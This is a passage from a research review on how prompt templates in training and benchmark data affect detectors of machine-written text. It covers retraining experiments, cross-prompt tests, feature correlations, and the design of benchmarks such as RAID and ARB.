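The human score has a weakness here, because a detector that called every text machine-written would get a perfect score of zero. AUROC compares machine texts with human ones, and it rules this out for the detectors trained with both prompts. For the June version, it was at least 0.988 on all three datasets, for both kinds of machine text. The original detector's AUROC on base-prompt texts was 0.98 for ELI5, 0.86 for news and 0.92 for Wikipedia articles. Park and colleagues report no AUROC for the detectors trained with only one of the prompts, so the comparison between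 one prompt and two relies on human scores.

### Had the detector learned only one prompt?

A summary of Park and colleagues' paper on a Hanyang University laboratory's website states the finding more strongly, saying that detectors had been learning to recognise text from one specific prompt instead of the difference between human and machine writing.

The figures before retraining contradict this. The base prompt is not one of HC3's prompts. It requires at least 300 words and leaves out "Explain like I'm five". HC3's English part also contains no prompts to continue news or Wikipedia articles. But the original detector gave the June version's base-prompt texts an average human score of only 4.83%, so what it had learned evidently carried over to another plain request and to other kinds of text. More plausibly, it had learned ChatGPT's default style, which appears under many simple prompts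 and changes when a user asks for a different style.

Not all the features that changed were specific to HC3. A zero-shot detector based on perplexity, which had never been trained on HC3, also became much worse at recognising texts from the June version of ChatGPT when they followed the style instructions. Some of the difficulty must therefore come from the texts being harder to tell from human writing in general. The instructions affected the zero-shot detector less for the March version, which fits a prompt-specific shortcut better.

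The detectors retrained on one prompt provide the most direct evidence for such shortcuts. Those trained only on base-prompt answers gave an average human score of 0.86% to the June version's base-prompt texts and 8.73% to its second-prompt texts. For the March version, the scores were 1.65% and 26.09%, a much wider gap.

The detectors trained only on second-prompt answers don't show the same pattern. If they had learned features of that prompt, they should have recognised its texts well and base-prompt texts poorly, but their scores on the two kinds of text were almost the same for the June version (9.13% and 9.44%). On second-prompt texts from that version, they did slightly worse than detectors trained without any such texts.

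Results for smaller training sets make prompt bias an even less likely explanation of these scores. With only 500 answers from each source, the detectors trained on the second prompt gave average human scores of about 1.1% to the June version's second-prompt texts and 1.5% to its base-prompt texts. With 1,000 answers, both averages rose to about 9%, and the rise was similar on all three datasets. Park and colleagues regard this rise as a sign of harmful bias in data from a single prompt, but a bias towards the second prompt should not make that prompt's own texts harder to recognise. One or more of the five training runs may have gone badly, but the averages alone can't show whether that happened.

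### New answers or a new prompt

For the June version, retraining on base-prompt answers alone achieved about 86% of the improvement from retraining on answers to both prompts. It lowered the human score on second-prompt texts from 57.68% to 8.73%, a fall of 49 percentage points, compared with 57 points when both prompts were used.

The March version gives almost the opposite result. Base-prompt answers lowered the average score by only 2.3 points, from 28.36% to 26.09%, while both prompts together lowered it by 26.3 points, so the base prompt alone accounts for about 9% of the improvement. The results also differ widely between datasets. Base-prompt answers reduced the score from 12.63% to 1.02% on Wikipedia articles, but hardly changed it on ELI5 and raised it from 28.81% to 34.45% on news articles.

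The base-prompt answers may have helped because they were new. ChatGPT had changed since Guo and colleagues collected HC3, and a detector may need recent examples whatever the prompt. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), detectors trained only on earlier model versions caught a much smaller share of abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 and Meta's Muse-Glimmer than detectors trained on the version in question. This held for all three prompts tested.

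*A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* also suggests that the choice of generating models affects how well a detector transfers between datasets. It compared two datasets from the ChangeMyView forum. A classifier trained on one, which included texts by 30 models, had a macro-F1 of only 0.45 on the other. The score rose to 0.85 when the machine texts in both were restricted to OpenAI and Llama models, even though the datasets still used different forms of prompt. The restricted training set was also better balanced between human and machine texts, which may have contributed to the gain.

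However, the base-prompt answers were longer than most of HC3's, as well as coming from a prompt that HC3 doesn't contain. Their formatting may also have differed, and the HC3 detector is sensitive to line breaks. The detector had already learned from HC3, so retraining it on even "one prompt" added to the variety of prompts it had seen. The experiment can't separate these effects, because Park and colleagues did not retrain the detector on new answers to HC3's original prompts.

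Park and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between having more answers and having more varied ones. At full size, the training set with both prompts contained 4,000 machine answers, twice as many as the sets with one prompt, so some of its advantage could come from its size. But the paper also reports results for 1,000 answers per source, where the two-prompt set has 2,000 machine answers, the same number as a full one-prompt set.

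| Machine answers used for retraining | June, base-prompt texts | June, second-prompt texts | March, base-prompt texts | March, second-prompt texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from each prompt | 0.68 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.83 |
| 2,000 from the base prompt | 0.86 | 8.73 | 1.65 | 26.09 |
| 2,000 from the second prompt | 9.44 | 9.13 | 11.89 | 10.02 |

The values are again average human scores in percent, and the first row averages the figures for the three datasets. With the same number of machine answers, the detectors trained on two prompts did much better on second-prompt texts. When Park and colleagues doubled the number of base-prompt answers from 1,000 to 2,000, the gap did not close, and the average human score on second-prompt texts rose slightly for both versions of ChatGPT.

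This supports the value of a second prompt more clearly than the full-size comparison does. The main remaining difficulty is that the two-prompt set has two machine answers for every human one, while the one-prompt sets have equal numbers. A detector trained on more machine texts may label more texts as machine-written, which lowers the human score even if it distinguishes the two classes no better. But the imbalance can't easily explain why the scores are so similar on base-prompt texts and so different on second-prompt texts.

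Fresh answers and varied prompts probably both helped, by amounts that depended on the version of ChatGPT. For the June version, retraining on new answers from one plain base prompt removed most of the detector's weakness, and adding the second prompt removed nearly all of the rest. For the March version, retraining on the base prompt alone left the detector almost as weak as before on ELI5 and news.

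### One model family and three datasets

All the generated texts in the retraining experiment came from GPT-3.5 models, and the two versions tested date from 2023. The human texts were English explanations, news and encyclopedia articles. Newer models may have a different default style or follow style instructions more closely, so these effects could be much larger or smaller today.

Even the detectors trained on both prompts had more difficulty with texts that another model had paraphrased. The human scores they gave these texts rose as Park and colleagues added training data. Park and colleagues suspect that the detectors had learned features that generalized across prompts but were still specific to ChatGPT. They recommend a dataset that varies other conditions as well as the prompt.

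Park and colleagues chose the second prompt because its instructions lowered the HC3 detector's score, so its answers were especially likely to correct the detector's weaknesses. A randomly chosen second prompt might have helped much less. Some dataset builders use larger pools of prompts, but *SENTRA* (2025), a paper on a trained detector, describes the templates in many benchmarks as far less varied than the prompts a detector is likely to encounter in use.

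Finally, all the retrained detectors started from versions already trained on HC3. The later cross-prompt test by Xia and colleagues avoids this by training a separate detector for each of six kinds of prompt. They chose none of the six to defeat a particular detector.

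## Six prompting strategies compared: does a detector trained on one recognise the others?

For their cross-prompt test, Xia and colleagues took 3,000 human texts from each of four sources: arXiv abstracts, CNN and Daily Mail news articles, Amazon product reviews, and long answers from ASQA, a question-answering dataset. Seven open models then wrote a counterpart to every text using each of six prompting strategies. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large, Solar, three sizes of Qwen2.5, and a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1.

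Four domains, seven generating models and six strategies make 168 combinations. For each combination, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned two small pretrained models, XLM-RoBERTa-base and DeBERTa-V3-small, on about 1,500 machine texts and as many human ones. They tested each detector on texts from all six strategies, keeping the generating model and the domain the same. This gives 1,008 accuracy figures for each of the two architectures, 840 of which come from testing a detector on a different strategy from the one it was trained on.

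### What each strategy asks for

The table shows the prompts for abstracts. The other domains have similar ones.

| Strategy | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Plain request ("0-shot") | The title, the subject area and a target length, with an instruction to write the abstract |
| Step by step ("0-shot CoT") | The same request plus "Let's think step by step" and an instruction to return only the abstract |
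| Worked example ("1-shot CoT") | A human abstract divided into context, method and results, with a sentence explaining each part; then a request for a new abstract |
| Three-shot | Three titles, each followed by its human-written abstract; then a new title |
| Style imitation | One human text, with an instruction to copy its style but ignore its content |
| Self-refinement | The plain request; then requests to criticise the result, make it more human-like and compare it with the human text, for up to three rounds |

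CoT stands for "chain of thought", a technique in which a model works through a problem in steps. "0-shot" means that the prompt contains no examples, and is unrelated to zero-shot detectors.

Each strategy uses the same prompt throughout a domain, so every detector still learns from a single template. The strategies differ mainly in technique, and none specifies a casual tone or a particular reader, as prompts written outside a benchmark often do. The style-imitation prompts assign the model a role, but only a generic one such as "academic paper writer".

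### What the cleaning removed and what it left

Before training, Xia and colleagues deleted whatever they thought would make the machine texts too easy to detect. They removed lead-ins such as "Certainly!", section titles, bullet points, numbered lists, placeholders in square brackets, character counts, and notes about how the model had written the text. They also cut the reasoning that the DeepSeek model prints before its answer. In the human texts, they normalised punctuation and deleted repeated spaces, web addresses and emojis.

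In a cross-prompt test, opening phrases like those in DetectRL can remain when the prompt changes and make a detector appear to transfer well. With lead-ins and lists removed, a detector has to use the wording and structure of the text, so the test comes closer to measuring style.

The paper's examples suggest that the cleaning was incomplete. One abstract by DeepSeek still contains "Here's a structured summary", followed by headings such as "Key Observations". Another, produced by self-refinement, begins with "Refined", probably left over from a title such as "Refined Abstract". A three-shot review by Llama still contains lists of pros and cons.

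The cleaning may also have added cues. Three of the DeepSeek abstracts contain the misprint "dopingand temperature-dependent", while the human abstract on the same topic has the correct "doping- and". The filter for list markers probably deleted the hyphen and the space after it, but only in the machine texts. In other examples, two clauses run together where there seems to have been a dash. A detector could use traces like these under every prompt, which would make transfer between prompts look easier than it is.

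### Accuracy on the same prompt

The detectors were usually almost perfect when trained and tested on texts from the same strategy. The accuracies below are XLM-RoBERTa's averages over the seven models.

| Accuracy on the training prompt (%) | Abstracts | News | Reviews | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 98.7 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 93.3 |
| Step by step | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 91.9 |
| Worked example | 98.8 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 97.3 |
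| Three-shot | 99.3 | 96.6 | 99.3 | 89.7 |
| Style imitation | 97.3 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 94.7 |
| Self-refinement | 99.1 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 96.5 |

A few scores were much lower than the averages. On Llama's three-shot news articles, XLM-RoBERTa reached only 78% and DeBERTa 79%, although both had trained on articles of this kind. On Llama's answers to questions, XLM-RoBERTa's accuracy was 85% for the plain request and 100% for the worked example. So the prompt affects how easy a text is to detect even when the detector was trained on texts produced with that prompt.

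### Accuracy on a different prompt

Changing the prompt had relatively minor effects on average among all the strategies except three-shot. When detectors trained on other prompts were tested on three-shot texts, or detectors trained on three-shot texts were tested on the others, accuracy fell to between 80% and 89%, averaged over models and domains.

These figures understate how many machine texts the detectors missed. The human half of the test data doesn't depend on the prompt, so for any one detector a fall in accuracy comes entirely from the machine half. With equal classes,

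accuracy = (share of machine texts detected + share of human texts recognised) / 2

If a detector recognises 98% of the human texts, an accuracy of 89% means it catches 80% of the machine texts, and an accuracy of 80% means it catches 62%. A detector that misses about one machine text in 50 under its own prompt may therefore miss more than one in three under another.

Some three-shot texts, such as Llama's news articles, are hard to detect whatever the detector was trained on, so part of the drop on three-shot texts isn't a failure of transfer. That part is small, because detectors trained on three-shot texts averaged about 96% on them. The difficulty of three-shot texts also doesn't explain why those same detectors did badly on texts from other prompts, which are mostly easy to detect.

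Xia and colleagues ran two further tests with the plain request, changing the generating model in one and the domain in the other. Detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar did poorly on text from Llama, while transfer between most other models was more stable. Changing the domain caused the largest losses. Detectors trained on abstracts scored as low as 57% on news articles, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Those trained on reviews or on answers to questions did better on news.

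The comparison suggests that the prompt matters less than the domain, at least for these six prompts. The comparison is imperfect because changing the domain also changes the human texts and the wording of the request. For example, the prompt for an abstract supplies a title, and the prompt for a news article a list of highlights.

An earlier result for CheckGPT, a trained detector, is similar in size. Its accuracy fell by about 7% when the prompts changed but stayed above 90%, according to experiments cited in *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text* (Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai, 2024).

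### Why the three-shot texts differ

The three human examples in the prompt may have made Llama's news articles read more like a person's writing. That doesn't fit the abstracts, where three-shot texts were slightly easier to detect than those from the plain request.

The template is another possible explanation. As printed, it presents the three human texts as if they were the model's own earlier replies, then gives a new title, with no instruction to write an abstract and no target length. A model has to infer the task from the examples, and in the printed case the DeepSeek model got it wrong. It described the study from outside, under headings, and speculated about the methods ("Likely employs advanced spectroscopic techniques"). The result is easy to tell from a human abstract, but it is also very different from the abstracts the same model wrote when asked for one.

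If many three-shot texts are like this, the drop in accuracy has less to do with style than with the model performing a different task. Length could also contribute. In the paper's example review, Llama's three-shot version is about four times as long as its response to the plain request.

DetectRL gives some indirect support for this explanation. There, a normal request followed the three human examples. A detector trained on plain requests transferred well to the prompt attacks, although opening phrases may have helped it.

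Xia and colleagues did not train a detector on several strategies at once, so their results can't show whether a mixed training set would close the gap, as it did when Park and colleagues retrained a detector on answers to two prompts.

### Eighty linguistic features

To find out what makes transfer fail, Xia and colleagues measured 80 features of the texts. These include sentence length, readability, vocabulary, sentiment, verb tenses, passive constructions, and the frequency of individual pronouns. For each feature f, they took the difference between its average value in the human and the machine texts, and asked how far this difference changed from training to test data:

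Δf = (f_human − f_machine) in training − (f_human − f_machine) in testing

In a cross-prompt test, the human texts come from the same source in training and testing, so their values almost cancel. The feature shift is therefore roughly the machine texts' value in testing minus their value in training.

In the DeepSeek example, "we" makes up 1.37% of the words in the human abstract, 1.16% in the plain-request version, and 0% in the three-shot version, where the model wrote about "the study" instead. The shift from the plain request to three-shot is (1.37 − 1.16) − (1.37 − 0) = −1.16 percentage points, and the shift in the other direction is +1.16.

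Xia and colleagues then calculated the Pearson correlation between the shifts and the accuracies, and reported only its absolute value. This correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that is accounted for by a linear relationship with the other.

| What changes | Accuracies compared | Strongest correlation, DeBERTa | Strongest correlation, XLM-RoBERTa | Features left after correction |
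|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1,008 | 0.11 (passive voice) | 0.12 (present tense) | 2 and 3 |
| Generating model | 196 | 0.42 (past tense) | 0.39 ("it") | 15 and 28 |
| Domain | 112 | 0.30 (passive voice) | 0.29 (passive voice) | 0 and 0 |

The last column applies the Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard of significance when researchers test many features at once. A few of the correlations for prompts meet this standard, but only because there are so many accuracies to compare. A correlation of 0.12 accounts for little more than 1% of the variation. The correlations for domains are larger, but they are based on only 112 accuracies and none meets the standard. Xia and colleagues take this to mean that broad differences between domains, not one dominant feature, cause the losses.

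The correlations for prompts may be weak partly because they use the direction of a feature's shift, while accuracy can fall whichever way the feature shifts. Suppose one detector is trained on plain-request texts and tested on three-shot texts, another is trained and tested the other way round, and each loses ten points of accuracy. The shift is −1.16 in one case and +1.16 in the other, so the two cancel out and the correlation is zero, even if the feature fully explains both losses. The calculation therefore tends to miss effects like that of the three-shot prompt, which caused trouble in both directions. The absolute size of the shift might have been more informative.

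Some correlations are much stronger within a single combination of model and domain, and Xia and colleagues report values of at least 0.7 in seven of 56 cases. The highest, 0.76, is for Llama's reviews, where accuracy correlated with the number of short sentences (ten words or fewer) and fell sharply when a detector trained on the worked-example strategy was tested on the others. For DeepSeek's abstracts, the frequency of "we" was the clearest signal. At the low end, DeBERTa's correlation for the largest Qwen model's abstracts was only 0.07.

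No single feature explains all the cases, and the two architectures didn't depend on the same features. When the generating model changed, for instance, the frequency of "it" correlated with XLM-RoBERTa's accuracy at 0.39 and with DeBERTa's at 0.24.

Some of the strong correlations could also be due to chance. Each combination has only 36 accuracies, one for each pair of training and test prompts. With 36 independent points, a correlation of about 0.33 is significant at the 5% level, and about four of 80 unrelated features would reach that level by chance. The 36 accuracies also aren't independent, because they all come from the same six sets of machine texts.

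### What the correlations leave open

A feature can correlate strongly with a detector's accuracy without influencing the detector. This could easily happen with the worked-example prompt for reviews, which asks for a title and a single paragraph. Llama's printed review starts with a title in quotation marks and contains no short sentences. A detector trained on such reviews might have learned to look for the quoted title, which would fail under the other prompts. Short sentences would still correlate with its accuracy, because they are rare in the same texts. Similarly, "we" in the DeepSeek abstracts could correlate with accuracy without influencing the detector, because it disappears when the model writes a structured summary instead of an abstract.

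Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't establish causes and call for controlled changes to the texts. For example, one could split the long sentences in Llama's reviews, leave everything else alone, and see whether the detector's classification changes. Dingfelder and Riess ran a similar test by adding an opening phrase to human texts. Testing a stylistic feature is harder, because rewriting a sentence usually changes several features together.

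### Rewording a request and adding a requirement

The plain and step-by-step prompts for an abstract differ by only two sentences, so it isn't surprising that detectors transfer well between them. *How You Prompt Matters!* had already distinguished small changes of wording from changes in what the user asks for. The researchers generated sets of 500 essays in three ways: by sampling repeatedly from one prompt, by rewording the request, and by adding one of 11 requirements, such as "Your essay must be logically organized." They measured how much existing detectors' F1 scores varied.

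| Standard deviation of F1 (points) | Same prompt | Reworded request | Added requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT essays, HC3 detector | 1.0 | 4.1 | 12.8 |
| ChatGPT essays, ArguGPT detector | 0.3 | 0.8 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 essays, HC3 detector | 1.1 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4 essays, ArguGPT detector | 1.1 | 2.4 | 14.4 |

ArguGPT is a RoBERTa detector trained on argumentative essays. In one case, a requirement in the prompt lowered the F1 score by 40 points. The instruction to use "a professional-level vocabulary" had the largest effect, followed by the instruction to vary word choice and sentence structure. Most other instructions had much less effect, perhaps because a chat model organises its essays and avoids spelling mistakes without being told.

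The effect depended on how well the model followed instructions. GPT-4 judged that Davinci-002, an older base model, met the added requirements in about half its essays, compared with 87% for ChatGPT and GPT-4. For Davinci-002, adding a requirement changed the scores less than rewording the request did. This suggests that newer models, which follow instructions better, should show larger effects, but the comparison covers only three models, and they differ in many other ways.

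A third detector, ChatGPT itself, was hardly affected. It received five human and five machine essays as examples before each decision, and its F1 score varied by no more than about 1.3 points. This suggests that the problem lies partly in training on a uniform prompt, although the ten examples were also much like the test essays.

Xia and colleagues might therefore have found larger drops if one of their prompts had specified a particular vocabulary. But their cross-prompt test isolates the effect of the prompt, whereas the HC3 and ArguGPT detectors were trained on other datasets, so their errors reflect every difference between those datasets and the new essays.

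### Zero-shot detectors and the missing prompt

The prompt affects zero-shot detectors too, but in a different way. A language model chooses each word given the prompt and the words so far. A detector that sees only the finished text has to estimate probabilities without the prompt:

with the prompt: (1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | prompt, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

without it: (1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens and wᵢ is the i-th token. The developers of the zero-shot detector Binoculars illustrated the problem with a request for text about a capybara astronomer. The word "capybara" is very likely after that request but very unlikely without it, so machine text on the subject can look surprising enough to pass for human.

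To measure the effect, Taguchi and colleagues had Llama 2 summarise news articles and compared the summaries with 200 human texts from the news dataset XSum. They ran ten zero-shot detectors twice, first on the texts alone and then with the original prompt in front of the machine texts. The detectors used the prompt to calculate probabilities but left its words out of the score.

| AUROC | Text only | With the prompt |
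|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood | 0.474 | 0.998 |
| DetectGPT | 0.453 | 1.000 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.819 | 0.958 |
| Binoculars | 0.877 | 0.999 |

All ten detectors improved by more than 0.1. But Taguchi and colleagues supplied a prompt only for the machine texts, which partly reveals which texts are machine-written. The prompt contains the article to be summarised, so the names and phrases in any summary become much easier to predict, whoever wrote it. A human summary would probably also have scored as more machine-like if the detector had been given its article. The second column therefore shows how strongly context changes the probabilities, but not how well a detector would work if given the prompt.

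The missing prompt and a mismatch between models could both have lowered the scores in the first column. Most of the detectors used GPT-2 XL, an older model from a different family, to estimate the probabilities of Llama 2's words.

In practice, a detector rarely has the original prompt, but it can give its scoring model a general one. *Glimpse* (2024) tested several such prompts. With GPT-4 as the scoring model, accuracy was 73% with an empty prompt and 97% with the best handwritten one. Across prompts, accuracy ranged from 91% to 96% with GPT-3.5 and changed little with two older base models. So even when a detector has no training data, its accuracy can depend heavily on the wording of a prompt, in this case one its own developers wrote.

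## RAID and ARB: keeping the template fixed and controlling its effects

A prompt's wording can change a detector's score a lot, so many benchmark builders give every model the same template to make the models easier to compare. They then look for other ways to limit the template's side effects.

To see what a shared template achieves, let r(G, t) be the share of texts by model G under template t that a detector catches. The gap between two models with two templates is then

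r(G₁, t₁) − r(G₂, t₂) = [r(G₁, t₁) − r(G₂, t₁)] + [r(G₂, t₁) − r(G₂, t₂)]

The left-hand bracket is the effect of changing the model, and the right-hand bracket is the effect of changing the template. If both models receive the same template, the right-hand bracket is zero and the whole gap is due to the models.

In RAID, Dugan and colleagues generated texts with and without a repetition penalty, a setting that makes a model less likely to reuse words. Among texts that three open chat models generated by random sampling, the zero-shot detector Binoculars caught 99.7% without the penalty and 60.6% with it. The models, titles and templates were the same, so the penalty must have caused the drop.

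One of RAID's comparisons doesn't meet this condition. Binoculars caught 91.7% of the texts by Mistral's chat model but 62.3% of those by the base model, which wasn't trained for conversation. Dugan and colleagues included both versions to isolate the effect of chat training. But a base model only continues the text it is given, so they gave base models a differently worded template. The 29-point gap therefore combines the effects of the model and the template.

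### RAID's templates

RAID has two templates for each of its eight domains, one for chat models and one for models that continue a text. For poems, the chat version is "Write the body of a poem titled", followed by the title and "Do not repeat the title." The continuation version starts "The following is the full text of a poem titled" and ends with the name of a poetry website and a colon.

| Domain | What the chat template requests | Instruction about the title | Website named in the continuation template |
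|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | The abstract of an academic paper | None | arXiv |
| Books | The body of a plot summary | Do not add one | Wikipedia |
| News | The body of a BBC article | Do not repeat it | BBC |
| Poetry | The body of a poem | Do not repeat it | PoemHunter |
| Recipes | A recipe | None | Allrecipes |
| Reddit | Just the body of a post | Do not repeat it | Reddit |
| Reviews | The body of an IMDb review | Do not add one | IMDb |
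| Wikipedia | The body of an article | None | Wikipedia |

Dugan and colleagues wanted their prompts to resemble real ones, so they used only the human text's title and requested no particular length or style. The drawback is that length can then help a detector, as with GPT-3's short texts.

Asking for a length also has a drawback. In DetectRL, many of Claude's opening phrases repeated the number of sentences the prompt had asked for. RAID's templates contain no such number for a model to repeat.

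### Two rounds of manual review

Dugan and colleagues settled the prompt wording in two rounds of manual review. In each round, they read 10 outputs per model in every domain, or 880 texts across 11 models and eight domains. They looked for endless repetition, comments by the model about its own answer, and other signs of machine generation. When a domain had problems, they looked for a general change to the prompt that fixed them without making other models' outputs worse. They then rewrote the templates and repeated the review.

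The review led to two main changes. Continuation models did much better when the prompt named the website the text supposedly came from, and chat models did better when told not to repeat the title. Dugan and colleagues say these changes improved the data significantly but didn't remove every case of repetition or commentary.

Reading ten texts is enough to reveal a common problem but can easily miss a rare one. If a share p of a model's texts in a domain contains a phrase, the chance that ten random texts all lack it is (1 − p)¹⁰. For a phrase in 98.5% of the texts, like the patterns in Claude's part of DetectRL, this chance is practically zero. It is 22% for a phrase in 14% of the texts, and 60% for a phrase in 5% of them. A review like RAID's would have caught DetectRL's worst problem before the full dataset existed, but could easily have missed some of the rarer ones.

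The review also does little to remove similarities that look natural in any single text. For one Reddit title, a question about an album's lyric sheet, the RAID paper prints the posts by all 11 models. Five contain "Thanks in advance", and most greet readers with a phrase such as "Hey everyone". The human post does neither. People do write such phrases on Reddit, so a reviewer would have no reason to object to any one of these posts. One title can't show how common the pattern is, or whether it would persist if the prompt did not ask for a Reddit post.

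### Formatting as a cue

Formatting can matter as much as wording. The human recipes in RAID combine a list of ingredients with numbered steps, while the chat template asks for a recipe without specifying a layout. If the models number their steps or mark their headings differently from the human recipes, a detector trained on RAID can use the difference to tell them apart.

RAID's results show that a detector can react strongly to layout. One of the benchmark's adversarial attacks inserts blank lines between about half of the sentences without changing the words. The detector trained on HC3 caught 44.8% of the machine texts before the attack and 5.2% after. The attack had little effect on most other detectors. For example, the detection rate of RADAR, a trained detector designed to withstand paraphrasing, went from 70.9% to 73.7%.

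The HC3 detector also failed on recipes. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught only 5.9% of the machine-written ones, so it was hardly more likely to flag a machine-written recipe than a human one. It caught 72.3% of machine-written abstracts. The layout of recipes may partly explain the difference, but recipes also differ from HC3's answers in vocabulary and purpose.

Dugan and colleagues tested only existing detectors on RAID, because they wanted to know how well these generalised. Detectors that weren't trained on RAID can't have learned the patterns its templates produce, so these results don't show how much a detector trained on RAID would gain from its formatting.

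### Above 99% in the shared task

That changed when other researchers began to train on the data. Nine teams submitted detectors to a shared task on RAID, held for a conference in January 2025. All the domains and models in the test data also occurred in the training data. Several detectors caught more than 99% of the machine texts at a false positive rate of 5%. In the original RAID evaluation, the best detector, the commercial product Originality, had caught 85.0% of the texts without adversarial changes.

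The organisers suggested that a detector can handle many domains and models at once if it has seen them in training. The result supports this, because a detector that relied on one model's opening phrase could not reach 99% on 11 models, eight domains and several generation settings.

Dugan and colleagues warned in the RAID paper that developers would specialise in whatever a public benchmark covers, and that reported accuracies would become too high again. They hoped that new versions and a hidden test set would help. RAID withholds the labels for 10% of its texts so that nobody can train on them. But these texts come from the same templates as the rest, so testing on them can't reveal a prompt-specific shortcut any better than testing on a random split.

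A detector with either general skill or knowledge of the templates would score well on the shared task, so its score can't show which one it has. RAID's variety in other respects doesn't solve this problem, because a large pretrained classifier can learn a different cue for each of the 88 combinations of model and domain.

The rise from 85% to more than 99% doesn't establish whether detectors exploit the templates either. Training on RAID exposes a detector to the templates, but also to the benchmark's models, generation settings, human sources, and the formatting of its human and machine-generated texts. Dugan and colleagues had already found that detectors do better on models and domains included in their training data.

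*Leidos at GenAI Detection Task 3* (2025) reports that its classifiers, built on a small version of RoBERTa, took the first four places in the task, and that the best of them also generalised to domains and generators left out of training. Leaving out a generator doesn't change the template, so success on a new generator could still depend on the prompt. Leaving out a domain is a better test, because each domain has its own template. But the wording hardly differs between domains, because most prompts ask for the body of some kind of text and give a title. A detector could therefore do well on a new domain partly because the prompt is so similar.

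Testing the shared task's detectors on RAID's domains and models, but with prompts they weren't trained on, would show more directly whether they still catch 99% of the texts.

### ARB: one wording for three kinds of machine text

ARB uses fixed templates for a different purpose. Perrone and Romano wanted to know whether a detector that recognises machine-generated text also recognises human text that a model has rewritten. They collected 1,800 human texts and had four models each produce three texts from every one: a direct generation on the same topic, a rewrite of the human text, and a rewrite of the model's own direct generation. This gives 7,200 texts of each kind.

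All the models received the same system prompt, an instruction that applies to every request. It told them to return only the requested text, without prefaces, explanations, headings or Markdown formatting. Google's Gemma model didn't accept a separate system prompt in this set-up, so Perrone and Romano put the instruction in the request itself.

The request came from one of three templates, one for direct generation and two for rewriting. The direct-generation template had slots for the topic and a minimum and maximum number of words. Perrone and Romano had sorted the human texts into three length bands (150–220, 221–350 and 351–500 words), with 200 texts per band from each source, and used the limits of the band in the prompt. The prompt therefore indicated the human text's approximate length but included little or none of its wording. The rewriting templates had a slot for the text to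 be rewritten and instructions to keep its meaning and approximate length but change the wording and sentence structure where possible.

Perrone and Romano used the same wording for every model and dataset. They left out instructions to "humanize" a text, imitate a persona or evade detection, since these would have added a second manipulation to the one they were studying. They also fixed the generation settings, with moderate randomness so that the outputs would not all sound alike. Random sampling only varies a model's answers to the same request, so it doesn't show how the model would have answered a different one.

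| Texts detected at a 1% false positive rate | Direct generation | Rewritten machine text | Rewritten human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |

Fixed templates make the last two columns comparable. The same model did both rewrites, with nearly the same instructions. If rewriting alone caused the detectors to fail, they should have missed the rewritten machine texts too. RADAR also did much worse on rewritten human texts (12.2%) than on direct generations (66.8%). Two older trained detectors caught less than 3% of each kind of text.

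Perrone and Romano found that the difference is also associated with how much the model changed each text, and they don't claim that the texts' human origin explains all of it. A fixed instruction doesn't control the amount of change, because a model told to rephrase "where possible" may leave more of one text unchanged than of another.

None of the five detectors had trained on ARB, so they can't have scored higher by learning its templates. But the scores depend on the instructions in the templates. If the instruction had been only to correct grammar, more of the human wording would probably have survived, and the detectors might have missed even more texts.

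Unlike Dugan and colleagues, Perrone and Romano removed nothing after generation. Their automatic checks flagged 145 of 21,600 machine texts (0.67%), nearly all for being shorter than 50 words. The checks covered short texts, refusals, other languages and duplicates, but not opening phrases, so the low figure doesn't measure how well the system prompt suppressed those phrases.

### Dropping the first sentence

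*Real, Fake, or Manipulated?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) dealt with opening phrases more simply. Its detector, HERO, sorts texts into eight categories: human-written, machine-generated, paraphrased by a model, reworked by a model to sound human, and translated by a model from one of four languages (one category per language). Each kind of request had a fixed prompt, which for a generated article consisted of the title and the approximate number of sentences in the original.

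Llama 3 often began its answers with a phrase such as "Here is the polished version:", which reveals the category. Wang and colleagues therefore started the detector's input at the second sentence. They describe this as a rule for the detector's input, so it presumably applies to human articles too. It needs to, because otherwise the detector could identify human texts by their ordinary first sentences.

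The rule needs no list of search patterns and works whatever the opening phrase says. It would also defeat the spoofing test on DetectRL, because it would remove the added line before the text reached the detector. But when a model's output has no opening phrase, the rule deletes a sentence of real content, which is a greater loss in a short text. It can also fail when the opening has two sentences. In "Sure! Here is the polished version:", a program that splits text at exclamation marks would remove only "Sure!". The rule also leaves in closing remarks, refusals of several sentences and a repeated order of ideas.

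Wang and colleagues trained the detector HERO on New York Times articles and Llama 3's versions of them. They measured mean average precision, which is 100 when, for every category, the detector ranks that category's texts above all others. HERO scored 98.3 on New York Times articles but 64.2 on articles from four other news organisations. The model and prompts were the same in both tests, so the drop must be due to the new source.

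HERO's score fell further, to 44.1, when the articles came from the New York Times but Qwen 1.5 wrote the machine versions. The prompts were again the same, but the two models ran with different sampling settings, so this comparison is slightly less controlled.

### Single prompts in 2026

Uniform prompts are still common in new work. In *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a zero-shot detector on seven datasets with 150 human texts each. Sixteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, continued each text from its first 30 tokens, so only that opening changed from one request to the next.

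For their main experiments, Guo and colleagues followed the protocol of an earlier detector paper. This probably helps explain why the practice persists. Developers want to compare a new detector with older ones, which is easiest if they generate the texts in the same way.

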